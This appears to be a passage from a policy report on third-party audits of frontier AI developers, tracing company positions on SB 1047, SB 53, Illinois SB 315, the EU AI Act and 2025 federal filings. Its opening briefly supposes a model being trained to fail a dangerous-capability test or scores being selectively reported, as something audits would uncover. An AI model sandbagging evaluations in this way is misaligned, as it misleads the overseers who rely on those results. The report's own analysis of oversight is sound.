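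Training records would help with both doubts. The logs might show that an earlier version scored much higher, or that staff ran the test five times and published only the lowest score. The auditor could learn from the training data whether the model had studied the relevant virology, and whether the company had taught it to fail this test. If the company removed the relevant papers before training and the model did badly at every stage, the auditor has an explanation for the low score and can check it.

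Even then, the auditor could not conclude that the model "cannot" help. A sample of the training records may omit something important, and a search tool added after the audit might give the model knowledge it lacked. The auditor could defensibly report that it found no sign of significant help when it tested the model with the safeguards off and examined a sample of the training records.

In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an auditor could switch off filters at AAL-1 but would need AAL-2 to remove every safeguard and see samples of the training data. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically get only the public interface, so most of them would see only the 300 refusals.

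### Missing standards and scarce auditors

Google told NTIA in 2023 that audits could provide assurance but would be hard to implement, Search Engine Journal reported. Three years later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticised OpenAI's 2026 framework because some of its requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues also say there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

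In 2024, Anthropic suggested starting with practice runs and introducing a small set of legally required tests later. It argued that a testing regime would take a long time to build and that nobody could learn what worked without trying it. This seems right to me as a way to develop standards, but it gives legislators little to put into a law now.

Auditors can check whether a company kept its promises even without agreed standards. But if a law required only this check, a company with vague promises would pass easily, and companies would benefit from promising less. Auditors need an outside standard to judge whether the promises themselves are good enough, and Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing regulations.

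Qualified auditors are also scarce. Anthropic told NTIA in 2023 that some auditors would need deep experience of machine learning. Many people with that experience own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares, require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, and recruit from universities, where many researchers have the technical skills. Qualified auditors may still refuse the riskiest work if they fear that a company will sue them over a bad report, so Brundage and colleagues also propose limited legal protection for audits done in good faith.

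If only a handful of companies had to be audited, the work would not require a huge auditing profession. But each company would probably supply a large share of its auditor's income. In other fields, auditors may have to treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below such a limit.

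### Secrets and stolen models

Anthropic warned NTIA that theft of its intellectual property could threaten national security, and asked for auditors who can protect that property. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. Those thefts are also a reason to audit security, since a company may not know how vulnerable it is to theft.

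Other businesses regularly show secrets to outsiders. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read confidential files while staying out of decisions in which the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would borrow several such methods:

- Auditors would work on the company's premises, or on devices that the company issues and monitors.
- Different auditors would see different parts of the most sensitive material, so that nobody could take all of it.
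- Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and face liability or professional sanctions for leaks.
- The company would run a model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, where the auditor could test it without copying it and the company could not see the test questions.

Anthropic and UK AISI have tried the enclave method using PySyft software, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The other methods are available now, and none requires the company to hand over a copy of the model file. But they can't stop an auditor from remembering a training method and going to work for a competitor.

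NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* reports that commenters identified lack of access to AI systems as one of the main barriers to accountability. A company that withholds access for security reasons therefore protects itself from criticism as well as theft. Outsiders can judge its motives partly by whether it lets auditors work on site under strict rules, which would remove most of the risk of theft.

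### Delays and checklists

Companies' complaints about delay have mainly been about government tests. In 2024, for example, four of them pressed UK AISI to say how long testing would take. Audits could cause longer delays, because an AAL-2 audit takes months. If the law required a new one before each release, the audit could take longer than the interval between two versions of a model.

Much of the work doesn't have to wait for a release, though. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, examining training runs and releases as they happen, and using software to watch for changes in between. Anthropic suggested a quick automated test for every system covered, followed by a thorough one only if the first found a possible problem. Either plan would shorten the delay, but a check that can stop a dangerous release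 must still finish before the release date.

Business groups have objected to fixed requirements more generally. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked NTIA for a flexible, voluntary approach based on risk. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that voluntary frameworks adapt better to changing risks, and that companies should spend their money on AI developers and engineers instead of auditors and lawyers.

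Supporters of audits share the concern that rules may not adapt to new dangers. If a rule counted the hours a company spent on hacking tests, the company could comply by running many hours of easy tests, which would leave its staff less time to deal with an unforeseen danger. Anthropic warned that a test that was easy to administer but failed to measure safety might achieve nothing.

Brundage and colleagues would set an audit's goals in advance and let auditors choose the methods. They also want an oversight body that can inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials, because loose rules let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. The body would be similar to the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Financial auditors still struggle with procedures that miss larger problems, so such a body would reduce box-ticking but not end it. Voluntary frameworks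 have a similar weakness, because a company that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones.

### Several governments, small companies and open models

Meta's Nick Clegg complained in 2024 about having to satisfy every jurisdiction separately on government testing. National audit laws could create the same difficulty. Anthropic, like Microsoft in 2023, proposed avoiding such duplication by having countries recognise each other's tests. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments endorse an oversight body's standards and appoint its board, but would also let the standards vary between countries, which would bring back some of the duplication. Mutual recognition works only if governments trust each other's auditors, and US export controls could prevent foreign auditors from seeing some of the evidence.

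The effect of mandatory audits on small developers, which would feel the cost most, depends almost entirely on who has to be audited. Anthropic proposed testing only a narrow set of the largest systems, which would exempt nearly all small companies. It also warned that tests that were accurate but hard to run would favour companies with more resources. One critic of OpenAI's 2026 proposals similarly said that governance of this kind "can become a moat dressed as maturity", longform.social reported. A small company that did build a frontier model would still have to pay for an audit, but this is hard to avoid because its model would be no less dangerous than a large company's.

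Open models are a harder case. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA, described the company as one of only a handful that had released both leading closed models, such as Gemini, and open ones, such as the smaller Gemma. Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024) described NTIA's work as a chance for Google and Meta, which had been promoting more open systems, to be heard in a debate that Microsoft and OpenAI had largely driven.

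In the pathogen example, the company with a closed model could argue that its safeguards kept customers from using the ability. A company that publishes the model file can't easily argue this, because users can retrain the model to remove the safeguards, so its model would have to pass with the safeguards off. The same rule would therefore be much stricter for Meta's open models than for Claude, even if nothing in its text referred to open models.

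Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that anyone openly releasing a dangerous model would have to build safeguards that survive retraining, and that this would be very costly. It admitted that it was "not an impartial actor" because it mainly sells closed models. It wanted independent bodies to decide which kinds of misuse were unacceptable. Brundage and colleagues do not address most questions about open models.

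### Objections to any audit, and objections to a bad one

A useful audit always requires a company to spend money, use staff time and share secrets, because an auditor who sees nothing confidential can't check much. Good security lowers the risk that those secrets leak. The shortage of auditors would also affect any scheme that began now, even a well-designed one. If an audit can block a release because of what a model does without its safeguards, it will restrict open models more than closed ones. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is.

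Long delays, rigid checklists, heavy costs for small companies and separate audits for every country are mostly problems of design, though avoiding separate audits also requires other governments to cooperate. The lack of standards should count against a law that requires auditors to certify a model as safe, but much less against one that requires them to check whether a company did what it promised. A company that objects only to bad design can propose a better one, with a threshold, a timetable and an overseer. In its 2024 text, Anthropic did this only in outline, limiting the tests to the largest systems without specifying a numerical threshold, a date or a single body to run them.

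## What did companies do when laws with audit or inspection duties were drafted?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union wrote specific duties for frontier AI companies, so companies could object to particular clauses and propose alternatives. Some did so in signed letters. Others left much of the arguing to trade associations, which makes it hard to tell what each company wanted.

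### The audit duty in California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses in late August. It required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model, and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

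From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was meeting these duties. The auditor might have found, for example, that staff had skipped a test, required by the company's protocol, of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The audit would have covered more than the company's own promises, because the legislature set the duty of reasonable care.

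1. The auditor, who had a right to see unredacted material, would describe the failure in a signed report and recommend improvements.
2. The company would publish the report, removing only what it had to in order to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. California's attorney general could demand the full version.
3. The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply.
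4. The state could seek a civil penalty only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The bill would have required companies to undergo third-party audits, but it did not provide for government inspections. State officials would have had no right to test a model or visit a data centre. They would have learned about a company mainly from documents, including the auditor's report, an annual statement of compliance and safety incident reports due within 72 hours.

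An earlier version, the legislature's amended *SB1047*, would have started the audits in 2028 and created a state Frontier Model Division. The division would have reviewed developers' certifications and set up a way to accredit auditors, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In August, legislators removed the division from the bill and moved the start of the audits to 2026. They gave the state's Government Operations Agency the power to write binding rules for auditors, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

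### Anthropic's two letters

In its first letter on the bill, dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered its support if legislators made a long list of changes. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. He wanted the state to require companies to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but to let them decide what it contained. Under his proposal, if a catastrophe followed, a court could consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company was liable.

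Dempsey called this approach deterrence. It would let companies adapt quickly, but it works least well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Dempsey's letter did not mention audits, although the bill by then required them. Anthropic had argued earlier that year that independent bodies should audit companies' testing, so the letter was an obvious place to support the clause or suggest a better one. Some of his requests would also have weakened the audits. Abolishing the Frontier Model Division would have removed the body meant to accredit auditors, and letting companies decide what went into their protocols would have left auditors little to object to. Dempsey also asked legislators to delete the customer checks for cloud firms, saying they duplicated "existing federal requirements", but the Commerce Department's rule on such checks was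 still a proposal.

Dario Amodei sent Anthropic's second letter to Governor Gavin Newsom four weeks later, after the August amendments. He described the amended bill as roughly halfway between the original and Anthropic's suggested version. He believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Legislators had removed the division from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. They had kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and most of the whistleblower protections that Anthropic thought too broad.

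This time Amodei discussed the audits. He worried that the Government Operations Agency would issue binding rules for auditors, who would also have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care". He thought this could produce well-defined standards if officials handled it well, but audits that missed the core of safety if they didn't. He also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable, and wrote that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans. He therefore objected much more to the state's control over how auditors worked than to the audits themselves.

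Anthropic became more favorable to the bill between July and August, largely because the bill had changed to meet several of the company's main requests. Amodei told Governor Newsom that compliance would probably be feasible for companies like Anthropic, but he stopped short of asking Newsom to sign the bill.

### Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed SB 1047 outright in a company letter of 21 August 2024 that did not mention audits. He argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts. He objected to giving enforcement powers to the attorney general and a new board, and warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

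In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a national licensing agency. SB 1047, the state bill that OpenAI opposed, was milder in several ways. It required no licence, and a developer could have filed its statement of compliance up to 30 days after first using or releasing a model. The federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported were milder still. As he described them, they would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. None of these would require OpenAI to let an auditor in. A company can consistently want federal regulation and oppose a state's version of it, but blocking SB 1047 would have left OpenAI with its voluntary commitments, at least until Congress did something more ambitious.

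Google wrote to legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, The Markup reported. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage the release of open models such as Llama, because developers would fear liability for what others did with their code. Microsoft also sent a long letter. Google's and Meta's own language was stronger than the labels in a legislative analysis from that period, which listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

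The amendments did not satisfy the main business coalition. On 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. The coalition noted that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Wiener had answered this point in hearings by arguing that nobody knew who would run these companies in a few years or what profit pressures they would face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill, told The Markup that companies would break their own rules under pressure. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval it needed. An annual audit could have found such a breach only afterwards, but the prospect of an audit might have discouraged it.

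Elon Musk broke with the rest of the industry two days before the Assembly vote, when he posted that California "should probably pass" the bill. Fortune reported that he said it was a tough call that would upset some people. His company, xAI, would have faced the same duties if it trained a large enough model. Musk did not say what he thought of the audit clause.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public a false sense of security. He then appointed a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach.

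### How two audit clauses disappeared

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's advice. On 16 July 2025, an Assembly committee followed the group's recommendation to use outside assessments and added annual third-party audits to the bill. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis (2025).

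Legislators had removed the audit requirement by early September. According to the committee's September analysis, they narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would still have to describe how they used third parties to assess catastrophic risk and report how far outside evaluators had been involved in assessing each new model, but a company that had used none could comply by reporting that.

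The summary of the changes does not attribute the audit clause's removal to anyone. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it. A company may disagree with a trade group it belongs to. According to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report posted on the blog meetrajeshwar, OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, and Wiener had appealed directly to major AI companies.

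Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the date of the amended text. It said it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington reached consensus. This was a clearer commitment than Amodei's letter the year before, because Anthropic backed a specific text before it became law. But the text no longer required audits, so the endorsement doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

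New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, seems to have followed a similar path. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says legislators first passed it with an audit requirement, which was then "quietly stripped" during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. The Springfield Business Journal instead reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The NYU account is more likely to be right, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also found no equivalent of Illinois' audit duty in New York law. It is unclear which companies pressed for the change.

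### Illinois makes the audits annual

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York had dropped this requirement. Much of the rest of the Illinois law came from those two states' laws, including duties to publish safety practices and report serious incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

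OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that it passed the House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, criticized the audit clause, telling a committee in May that the state would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Anthropic supported the bill even though it had raised a similar worry about auditors and "reasonable care" in 2024.

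OpenAI's change was larger. In 2024 Kwon wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that states should limit themselves to matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. This was the company's main argument against SB 1047. Two years later OpenAI gave up that argument and supported a state law on catastrophic risk that a state attorney general would enforce. The company still wanted federal rules, so it may have come to see state laws as a useful stopgap or as a model for Congress.

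The duty had also become easier to accept.

| | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 | SB 315, which Pritzker signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an auditor? | Developers of models that cost over $100 million in computing power | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| What does the auditor check? | All the developer's main safety duties, including reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whether the company follows its own published safety framework |
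| What is the maximum civil penalty for a first violation? | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |
| When do audits start? | 2026 | 2028 |

An auditor in Illinois will have less room for subjective judgement than TechNet suggested, because the audited company writes most of the standard. This also rewards companies for writing vague frameworks. The penalty is small too, since a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. That is about what the cheapest audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level would cost, by their estimate. Fines for later violations can reach $3 million each. A large company would probably comply anyway to protect its reputation, but the fine alone gives it little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

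SB 315 is nevertheless the clearest case of OpenAI and Anthropic supporting a duty to let outsiders examine them. Their support also had a commercial advantage, since the law will bind any competitor above the revenue threshold.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California took up outside assessment of AI again in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that will assess AI systems, under the direction of the Government Operations Agency. The framework is voluntary, according to a press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, and takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

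Neither law appears to require a developer to hire an auditor, but they address the shortage of qualified auditors and the lack of standards for them. If the registry works, a later legislature could add a duty to use it. The registry could also let companies argue that California already has a system and doesn't need such a duty.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the two bills. The signed version of SB 813 puts its framework under an existing agency, according to McNerney's release. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* describes the bill as creating a standards commission, but this seems to come from an earlier draft. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, that draft would have had a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission write the criteria for auditors and set procedures for suspending their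 registration. Replacing the commission with an existing agency was much like what legislators did in 2024, when they replaced the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had openly asked for the 2024 change, but it is not clear who asked for the one in 2026.

### The European Union's power over models

The European Union went further than any American state, because its officials can themselves demand access to a model. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice a month earlier to help companies comply. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A company is exempt if, for example, it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

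OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the clause on evaluators, so its decision to leave out the transparency and copyright chapters is no evidence that it was hostile to outside testing. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act. His complaint has some basis on evaluators, since the Code spells out a duty that the Act states much more generally. Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act.

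Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company the size of Google or Meta could be fined billions of euros. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code.

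This amounts to a power of inspection, the first that a foreign authority has held over American frontier companies. Unlike nuclear inspection, it comes from the law of the market where the companies sell their models, so it required no treaty with the United States. That legal basis also limits the power, because a company could argue that the Act does not apply to a model it keeps off the European market, and it might keep its most dangerous model off that market.

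By 26 August, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and were the first regulatory step under the Act. Among other things, the Commission asked what access companies give to external evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* reported. The answers could show whether signatories have kept their promise on outside testing under the Code, though the Commission may not publish them.

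The AI Office may struggle to do much more than ask. It had about 140 staff earlier in 2026, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Evaluating one frontier model could occupy many of them for weeks. The Union has also delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, a category OpenAI tried to keep its tools out of in 2022. The rules will now apply from December 2027 to most such systems and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

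### Who supported what

The table gives each company's own position where there is evidence of one. A dash means that the company's position is unclear, not necessarily that it said nothing. The table omits the RAISE Act because the reports of industry pressure on its audit clause do not name the companies responsible.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU Code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
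|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changed from conditional support to cautious approval | Signed | Supported, after the audit clause had gone | Supported | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | No public opposition | Supported | Supported |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Signed | – | – | – |
| Meta | Critical letter; formally "concerns" | Refused | No public opposition | – | – |
| Microsoft | Letter, apparently opposed | Signed | – | – | – |
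| xAI | Musk supported it; no company letter | Signed the safety chapter only | – | – | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic became more willing to accept compulsory audits between 2024 and 2026, but it is hard to say how much more, because the audits also became less demanding. The Illinois proposal lacked SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and had smaller penalties, so the companies' response to it is weaker evidence of a change of mind. Their models also became far more capable in those two years, which could have sincerely changed executives' views. Both companies also wanted a federal law, which becomes more attractive to the rest of the industry as the number of differing state laws grows.

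This report has no comparable evidence that Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI supported a law requiring them to hire an auditor. Google and Microsoft signed a European code with a clause on outside evaluators, but the code is voluntary and signatories can withdraw.

In their letters about SB 1047, Kwon and Dempsey wrote at length about the bill without discussing the audit duty, and the passages reported from Google's and Meta's letters concern innovation, liability and open models. The companies may not have minded the audits much, or they may have thought it unwise to object publicly to an independent check on their safety and easier to attack the state body that would supervise it. In Illinois, where the audit was the main new duty, TechNet made the objection, so no frontier company had to object in its own name.

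Trade groups make it particularly hard to tell where a company stood. Transformer reported that in 2024 every major AI company, including OpenAI and Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 directly or belonged to a group that did. A company can support a bill in its own name while its membership fees help pay for lobbying against it. It may also have argued against its trade group's position in private and lost. California's lobbying disclosures don't resolve this, because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not the clauses it wanted to change.

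The most important gap in the record is who asked for the audits to be removed from SB 53, because the removal happened within two months and the companies had the chance to defend a clause that would not have taken effect until 2030. Messages between lobbyists and legislative staff could show who did, as documents TIME obtained from the European Commission showed what OpenAI had requested in Brussels.

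## Did the companies retreat from international oversight in 2025?

OpenAI retreated. In 2023 its leaders asked for licences, compulsory audits and eventually an international authority with inspectors. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and for protection from state AI laws. The other companies changed their positions less, partly because most of them had never asked for international inspection.

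### The question the White House asked

In February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what an "AI Action Plan" should include. NITRD, the federal research programme that published the request, said the plan would help "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy* puts the number of responses at more than 10,000. Companies also knew the new administration's attitude, because Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

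This makes comparisons with 2023 harder. That year, NTIA asked how to hold AI developers to account, so a company that wanted audits had an obvious place to say so. A company answering the White House in 2025 had to raise the subject itself, with officials who had signalled that they did not want to hear about it. Silence in these submissions is therefore weak evidence that a company changed its mind, much weaker than an explicit request for the opposite of what it wanted in 2023.

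### OpenAI's trade

OpenAI (2025) put federal preemption of state AI laws first among its proposals, noting that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. It proposed that the Commerce Department run a single office for AI companies, perhaps a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute. Companies would work with the office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities. The government would set up facilities for testing on secure federal premises. In return, companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave SB 1047, the California bill with the audit duty, as an example of such rules. It conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

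The company was offering little new. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most of the top AI firms, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for government testing under Biden. The exemption would have been new, and it could have replaced a compulsory audit of the company with an optional test of its model.

OpenAI's submission mentions audits only where it discusses selling AI to the government. OpenAI wanted agencies to accept standard commercial security audits while a product waited for full federal approval. These audits would check whether the product protects its users' data, not whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises.

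OpenAI proposed a "Compact for AI" in which American allies would pool capital and supply chains and agree on common standards for protecting data centres. It also wanted the US government to encourage controls built into chips, which could keep American chips in less trusted countries from reaching China. Harack and colleagues had considered similar hardware as a way for states to verify each other's compliance, but OpenAI wanted it so that the United States could control its customers.

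In a filing of the same kind in June 2023, OpenAI told NTIA that it supported registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. The 2025 filing does not propose licensing and makes no exception for more powerful systems, so the difference in the questions cannot explain the whole change.

### Google's home-government tests

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. It said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on AI model development. This would rule out much of what Microsoft and Amodei proposed in 2023, when both wanted checks at several stages before a model's release.

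Google did have a plan for international testing, which it called "test once, run everywhere". It wanted governments to accept a norm of "home government" testing, under which a developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of rigorous tests for national security dangers. Other countries would accept the results and let the developer sell there without further government evaluations.

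CAISI might test whether a new Gemini model helps with biological weapons and hacking, and Britain and the European Union would rely on its findings. This would save time, and fewer people would handle the most sensitive material. But those governments would have to trust an American agency's tests of an American company, perhaps without seeing classified results. They would also have no remedy if the home government stopped publishing, as CAISI had by 2026, or tested badly.

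The idea predates 2025. Microsoft proposed mutual recognition of safety evaluations in 2023, and the governments at Bletchley Park agreed that each would see to the testing of models developed in its own country. Hassabis said that autumn that there might one day be an equivalent of the IAEA that audits AI. But Google had moved away from that view by 2025, when it wanted common international standards and risk thresholds but national testers. It also said the Commerce Department should develop voluntary evaluations.

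### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements with companies. It wanted NIST to develop national security tests and a protocol for running them systematically, and the government to have the secure computers and expert staff to do the work. It also wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "like Anthropic should be required to test their systems".

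This is more conditional than Anthropic's 2023 filing to NTIA, which urged the government to require outside red-teaming before the release of advanced systems. Much of the evidence needed to meet the condition would also have to come from voluntary tests, which a company could refuse. Anthropic supplied some evidence itself, reporting that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting aspects of biological weapons development and that exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed this.

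Microsoft had not published its full submission when Meyer compared the companies' proposals, so the closest comparison is between Brad Smith's Senate testimonies. In September 2023 he supported licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. His three requests to Congress in May 2025 did not include licensing. He asked for support for innovation, faster adoption of AI and the right approach to exports, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of the hearing.

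One part of Microsoft's old plan survived in a different form. Meyer reported that Smith called in a blog post for the Commerce Department to get more resources to enforce a rule allowing advanced chips to be exported only to data centres the US government certifies as trusted and secure. The rule was meant to keep American chips away from China, whereas the data-centre licences Microsoft proposed in 2023 were meant to make powerful AI safe.

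Meta had not proposed inspection, so it had no such proposal to abandon. In a filing to NTIA, Meta (2024) cited a United Nations resolution on AI with approval and asked for American support for open-source AI in international forums. A year later, it devoted most of its White House submission to the same cause, but based its case on competition with China. According to Platformer, Meta warned that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard.

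Platformer also counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's, but it appears at least three times in OpenAI's. Counting the word can also miss requests for testing made in the name of national security, as Anthropic's was. All five companies and Amazon belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which asked the government to keep investing in the science of AI safety and security because many questions about how to test models remained open.

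### Altman's two testimonies

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, before a different committee. In 2023 Senator Durbin had marvelled that companies were asking for regulation. In his opening statement at the 2025 hearing, the chairman, Ted Cruz, said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported a paternalistic approach. He attacked Biden's executive order as a step toward audits and risk assessments.

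When Cruz asked about a European-style system in which the government must approve AI in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had proposed a licensing agency, which would also have required approval in advance.

Altman could argue that he was rejecting something different from his own scheme. Cruz's question was loaded, because the EU's AI Act does not generally require a government to approve a general-purpose model before its release. Altman's scheme would have covered only models above a high threshold, but he did not make an exception for such models in 2025. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, he said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, including Smith, answered yes. Altman did agree with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, a principle broad enough to fit both of his testimonies.

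The table pairs documents of the same kind.

| Company and kind of document | Earlier position | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Senate testimony | Licences, tests before release, independent audits | Prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| OpenAI, filing to a federal agency | Licences for the most capable future models | Voluntary partnership; exemption from state laws |
| OpenAI, post on superintelligence | International authority with inspectors | Cooperation with agencies of several countries |
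| Anthropic, filing | Compulsory outside red-teaming before release | Compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| Google, filing | Audits useful but hard to carry out | Voluntary evaluations by the home government |
| Microsoft, Senate testimony | Licences for models and data centres | Innovation, adoption and exports |
| Meta, filing | Support for open models, citing the UN | Support for open models, citing China |

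### Preemption and political money

Preemption affects oversight because state legislatures were the only ones in the United States close to requiring outside audits. If Congress blocks state laws without passing its own, companies are left with their voluntary commitments.

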